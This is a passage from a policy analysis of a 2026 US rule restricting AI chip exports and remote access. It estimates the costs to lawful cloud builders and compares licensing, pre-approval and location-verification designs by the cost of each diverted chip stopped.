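Several widely reported numbers look like costs of the November rule but measure something else.

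| Figure | Why it is not the cost | What to use instead |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion of data center investment that Malaysia approved in nine months | Companies may still build the projects, or may never have intended to | Lost returns on projects that companies cancel because of the rule |
| $104 billion that Nvidia booked in Singapore | Most of the chips went elsewhere | Chips that arrive in the affected countries |
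| $500 million of halted loans to Aolani | The banks still have the money | Lost profit and wasted spending on the project |
| The value of servers that Nvidia is holding back | A late order is not yet a lost one | The cost of each day's delay, until the buyer cancels |

Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026) notes that Nvidia's shipment stop may be temporary, so a cost estimate made now should give one figure for a short pause and another for permanent cancellation.

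Some errors make the cost look too small. *Commerce Seeks Input on Annoying Licensing Forms* summarizes a BIS paperwork notice that lists 97,456 hours of work a year for 2.2 million respondents and an annual monetary cost of $0. The zero leaves out the value of people's time, which would be $9.7 million at $100 an hour. The hours cover only filling in and sending information, and average less than three minutes per respondent. Counting only license denials also understates the cost.

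### The break-even test

Once the total is ready, the test is a single division:

Cost per chip stopped = cost to lawful trade ÷ diverted chips stopped

If, for illustration, a measure costs lawful companies $300 million a year and stops 20,000 chips, the cost is $15,000 per chip stopped. That rises to $30,000 if it stops only 10,000 chips and falls to $7,500 if it stops 40,000. Whoever uses the test then has to judge whether keeping one chip from a smuggler is worth that much.

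A chip counts as stopped only if the smuggler doesn't replace it. If smugglers lose 20,000 chips in Malaysia but buy 10,000 replacements through the Philippines, the measure has stopped 10,000. The type of chip matters too, since 20,000 B300s have nearly four times the computing power of 20,000 H100s. A mix of chips is therefore better counted in H100 equivalents.

BIS did not quantify the computing power at issue when it announced the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), so it has not supplied a figure to divide the costs by. Bureaucracy Times adds that the rule leaves open how officials will measure success and how much of the problem they could have solved by enforcing existing controls better.

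Keeping a chip out of China has no market price, but US policy gives some indication of its value. BIS now considers licensing direct sales of certain chips to China, provided that shipments of a product to China and Macau are no more than half of those to American customers (Federal Register, 2026). It would be odd to spend $60,000 keeping an H200 from a Chinese buyer that could get one under license. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have no such legal route, so keeping one of them out of China is probably worth much more.

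*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes the H200 licenses and the growing interest in cloud restrictions as mixed signals about US goals. Until the government settles on those goals, people can accept the same cost estimate and still reasonably disagree about whether the rule is worthwhile.

### Three designs in one imagined market

In a hypothetical group of countries, lawful buyers place 1,000 orders a year, each for 400 chips worth $20 million in total. Smugglers place another 50 orders of the same size, trying to divert 20,000 chips a year. The example includes no American-owned buyers or Chinese tenants.

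If every buyer needs a license, each application costs $20,000 and delays delivery by 60 days. BIS stops 80 percent of the smugglers' orders but wrongly refuses 5 percent of the lawful buyers' orders, and each of those lawful buyers loses $5 million.

Under **pre-approval of trusted buyers**, forty approved companies place 700 of the lawful orders without individual licenses, and each company spends $1 million a year meeting the terms. Ten of the smugglers' orders also come from approved companies that BIS misjudged. All other buyers need a license, as in the first design.

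Under **location verification with lighter licensing**, checks cost $100 per chip over its lifetime, including development and some inspections. Paperwork falls to $5,000 per order, the wait to 10 days and wrongful refusals to 1 percent. The risk of exposure and the remaining licensing together stop 60 percent of smugglers' orders.

| Yearly cost to lawful trade | Licenses for every buyer | Pre-approval | Location verification |
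|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and running costs | $20 million | $46 million | $45 million |
| Delay | $798 million | $239 million | $139 million |
| Wrongful refusals | $250 million | $75 million | $50 million |
| **Total** | **$1,068 million** | **$360 million** | **$234 million** |
| Diverted chips stopped | 16,000 | 12,800 | 12,000 |
| **Cost per chip stopped** | **$67,000** | **$28,000** | **$19,000** |

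When every buyer needs a license, local cloud builders bear nearly all of the cost because they have to wait. Smugglers who deceive the officials still get 4,000 chips. The estimate depends most on how long buyers wait. If they learn to apply early and lose only 15 days, the cost per chip falls to $29,000, but if they lose 135 days, it rises to $129,000.

Pre-approval shifts the burden toward small companies. Two orders a year repay the $1 million cost of approval, because each approved order avoids a 60-day wait that costs $840,000. A builder with one order a year still faces the wait and may lose customers to approved rivals. The design is also vulnerable to smugglers who order through approved companies. If they place 30 of their 50 orders this way, it stops only 6,400 chips, at a cost of $56,000 per chip. A single company as large as Megaspeed could do that much damage.

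Chip companies would pay to develop location checks and pass some of the cost on to buyers, who would also have to accept monitoring. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate checks based on response times as highly effective and not invasive, but note that they reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, before anyone has switched them on. A smuggler could divert servers at that stage, and BIS would learn only that the servers had never reported in. By then the servers might be in Shenzhen, so the design relies on fear of punishment. If that fear deters half as many smugglers as assumed, the cost rises to $39,000 per chip.

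None of the three designs would stop Chinese companies from renting chips.

The average cost per chip can also understate the cost of stopping additional chips. Licensing every buyer stops 4,000 more chips than location verification does, but costs $834 million more, or $209,000 for each extra chip. A government that valued a stopped chip at $100,000 should therefore choose location verification over licensing every buyer, even though all three designs would be worthwhile on average.

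That result depends on untested assumptions, above all that location verification stops 60 percent of the smugglers' orders. If it stopped only 30 percent, the same government should choose pre-approval, which would stop 6,800 more chips for about $19,000 each.

### Deciding who needs a license

A size threshold spares small buyers at almost no administrative cost, but smugglers can evade it by splitting their orders. For example, a 400-chip order could become eight orders of 50 chips from eight new companies. BIS could combine the orders of companies with the same owner, but sellers would then have to trace the owners of the small buyers the threshold was supposed to spare.

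Setting the November rule's limit on Chinese tenants means choosing how much computing power to tolerate. Doubling the threshold to 24,000,000 TPP would let each tenant rent 400 B300s without a license instead of 200. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers key issues that industry should consider commenting on.

The exemption for American-owned buyers requires monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Data centers that BIS has approved as validated end users report twice a year and keep inventory logs. BIS could offer similar terms to any buyer in the five countries, wherever its parent company is based. It would lose a test that officials can apply quickly by looking up an address, and someone would have to check that the safeguards were real.

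Avellar and Grunewald suggest having independent auditors, accredited by BIS, do some of this checking. No accreditation system exists yet, and an auditor paid by the data center has a reason to be lenient. Auditors can also be fooled, as the Super Micro case suggests.

Another proposed check is harder to cheat. An auditor would pick some chips at random and ask the buyer to return them at short notice, which a buyer that had sent its chips to China couldn't do. If this took one eight-chip server offline for a month, an honest buyer would lose about $8,000. Honest buyers would also dislike the interruption and might ask who pays for shipping.

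### Giving companies time and answers

Companies need time to adapt to a new rule, but smugglers can use the same time to stock up. BIS issued its earlier chip rules as interim final rules partly to prevent stockpiling, according to *Export Controls* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Limiting a grace period to orders signed before the announcement would prevent most of this stockpiling. In the imagined market, exempting 60 days' worth of existing orders from the license for every buyer would save lawful companies about $176 million and let through about 2,600 more diverted chips. The real saving would probably be larger, because buyers whose servers are almost finished can't make up for the wait by applying early.

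In April 2026, BIS extended the deadline for chip designers to apply for approved status from April 13 to December 31, according to *More Time for Techies*. The extension took effect only six days before the old deadline, so companies that had rushed to prepare an application gained little. Announcing it in January would have saved more money without weakening enforcement any further.

Written guidance is cheaper still. Data center operators with large Chinese tenants have 90 days to obtain a license, so they need to know what a successful application looks like. BIS could publish a model application and explain how it adds up small tenants. If this saved 10 hours of legal work on each of 1,000 orders, at $800 an hour, companies would save $8 million. They would save more if BIS returned fewer incomplete applications, since delaying all 1,000 orders by one day costs $14 million. Smugglers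 can read the guidance too, so BIS would want to keep some of the warning signs it looks for private.

Faster decisions save the most. In the imagined market, cutting the wait from 60 to 30 days under universal licensing saves $399 million a year, more than the total cost of pre-approval. A strict time limit could achieve this in theory by approving every application that BIS hasn't decided by day 30. But smugglers would benefit whenever BIS was busy, and officials might deny doubtful applications just to meet the deadline.

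Hiring more staff would be safer. Fifty extra licensing officers at $250,000 each would cost $12.5 million, less than one day of waiting costs. The obstacle is that US law doesn't let BIS charge for license applications, so American taxpayers would fund the officers while foreign cloud builders received most of the savings. The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave the agency short of resources.

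### Relying on other governments

The United States could also waive its license requirement for countries that run their own checks. This would ease their resentment at being on a list, but Washington would then depend on officials who answer to another government and may hesitate to investigate a large local employer.

If local officials in the imagined market took 15 days instead of 60 but stopped only half of the smugglers' orders, lawful companies would save about $600 million a year and 6,000 more chips would be diverted. That is a saving of $100,000 per extra diverted chip. The agreement would look attractive if most of those chips were H200s, but much less so if they were B300s.

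### What the interested groups want

The chip industry asks mainly for controls that apply to its foreign competitors too. The first recommendation in the Semiconductor Industry Association's (2025) October comments on the Affiliates Rule was to avoid unilateral controls that put American companies at a disadvantage. Joint controls would make it harder for customers to switch suppliers, but negotiating them with allies takes time, and smugglers can keep working in the meantime.

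Enforcement advocates mostly want wider coverage. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule as an important step toward keeping chips out of the wrong hands. Five months earlier, the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) had endorsed the Remote Access Security Act, arguing that controls on physical chips alone fall short. These groups say less about how much of a burden lawful buyers should bear, which is a real omission. But they are right that a less burdensome rule may achieve little if it leaves chip rental open.

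The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version of the bill defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. A broader definition would bring more cloud companies under the law and raise compliance costs. It might also reduce lost business, because companies that now turn away customers because the law is unclear would know what it requires.

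No comments on the November rule had surfaced by early December, when the comment period was still open. BIS accepts confidential business information if the company justifies the secrecy and also files a public version. A cloud builder could therefore show officials its contracts, delivery dates and refused orders without revealing them to competitors. Ten such submissions would probably improve the estimates above more than further general warnings about lost sales.
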